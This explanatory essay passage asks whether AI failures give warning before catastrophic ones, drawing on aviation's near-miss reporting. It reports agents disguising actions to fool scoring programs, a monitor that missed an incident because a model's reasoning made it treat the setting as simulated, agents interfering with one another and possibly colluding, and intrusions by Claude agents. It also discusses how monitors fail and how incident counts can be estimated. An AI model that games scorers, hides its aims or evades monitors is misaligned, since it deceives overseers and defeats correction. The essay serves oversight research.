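So far, developers have responded quickly once a failure is public, and some of the repairs seem to work, but they have been slow to notice failures and have often misunderstood them at first. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted by Huamani and Chan, says that people don't tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". AI developers also have to learn from failures faster than airlines do, because a more powerful next model would make the same mistake more dangerous.

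### Whether more capable systems would still give warning

Failures are less useful as warnings when each one is more likely to be catastrophic. Suppose each failure of an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. There is then a 99 per cent chance that the first ten failures will pass without one (0.999¹⁰), which would give people plenty to study. If the chance is 1 in 5, that probability falls to about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). These figures are invented, and the example assumes that people notice every failure.

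Failures in more capable systems might also be harder to notice. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained actions that agents had disguised. The disguised actions were small trials meant to fool the scoring program, but people investigating the agents would read the same transcripts. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model did not try to conceal anything, yet Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

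Large groups of agents may be easier to catch than single ones. The July agents interfered with each other's work and argued about tactics, and so many were active in late June and early July that they overloaded one of OpenAI's services. If each of 700 agents independently had even a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan, at least one would almost certainly expose it. But copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so their decisions are not independent. Some agents stopped taking part, but that alone does not alert anyone.

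The incidents are therefore good warnings about agents that pursue a task recklessly, but much weaker evidence about systems that recognise tests, hide their aims and wait. The best warning of such systems might come from earlier systems that tried to deceive people and did it badly.

### What record would decide it

Aviation improved how it shares warnings after a crash that a shared report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, because the crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential scheme for reporting such near misses. The scheme gives people who report honest mistakes some protection from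 penalties.

AI has no equivalent that covers every developer. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, the questions would include which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fix would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and Anthropic has given it at least eight weeks to study the Claude intrusions.

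A useful record would list every serious incident, when it began, who noticed it and how long that took. It would also give the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong, since four intrusions in a thousand exercises would be a much higher rate than four in a million. Most importantly, it would show whether the same cause produced another incident after the developer thought it had fixed the problem, as happened at OpenAI between 5 and 8 July.

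Investigators can use a method that ecologists use to count fish to estimate how many incidents they have missed. If one search finds *a* incidents, a second finds *b*, and *c* appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions. A much wider one, covering about 481 million transcripts, found the same three and one more. That gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which suggests that the searches missed none. But four cases is a very small sample, and the formula assumes independent searches. Both searches used AI to read transcripts, so misleading reasoning in a transcript might have caused both to miss the same incident.

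A year without incidents would be ambiguous, because models might have become either safer or better at hiding misbehaviour. Developers could tell the difference more easily if outsiders regularly staged harmless intrusions without telling the monitoring team, and published how many the team caught. The view that smaller failures give warning in time would gain support if monitors caught nearly all of these intrusions within minutes, and if real misbehaviour fell in tests that developers had not seen, even as models became more capable. It would lose support if the same causes recurred, delays grew longer and victims were the first to discover more of the incidents. For now, all the public incidents come from a single year, and the outside investigation of Anthropic's four incidents is still too recent to show whether the repairs will last.
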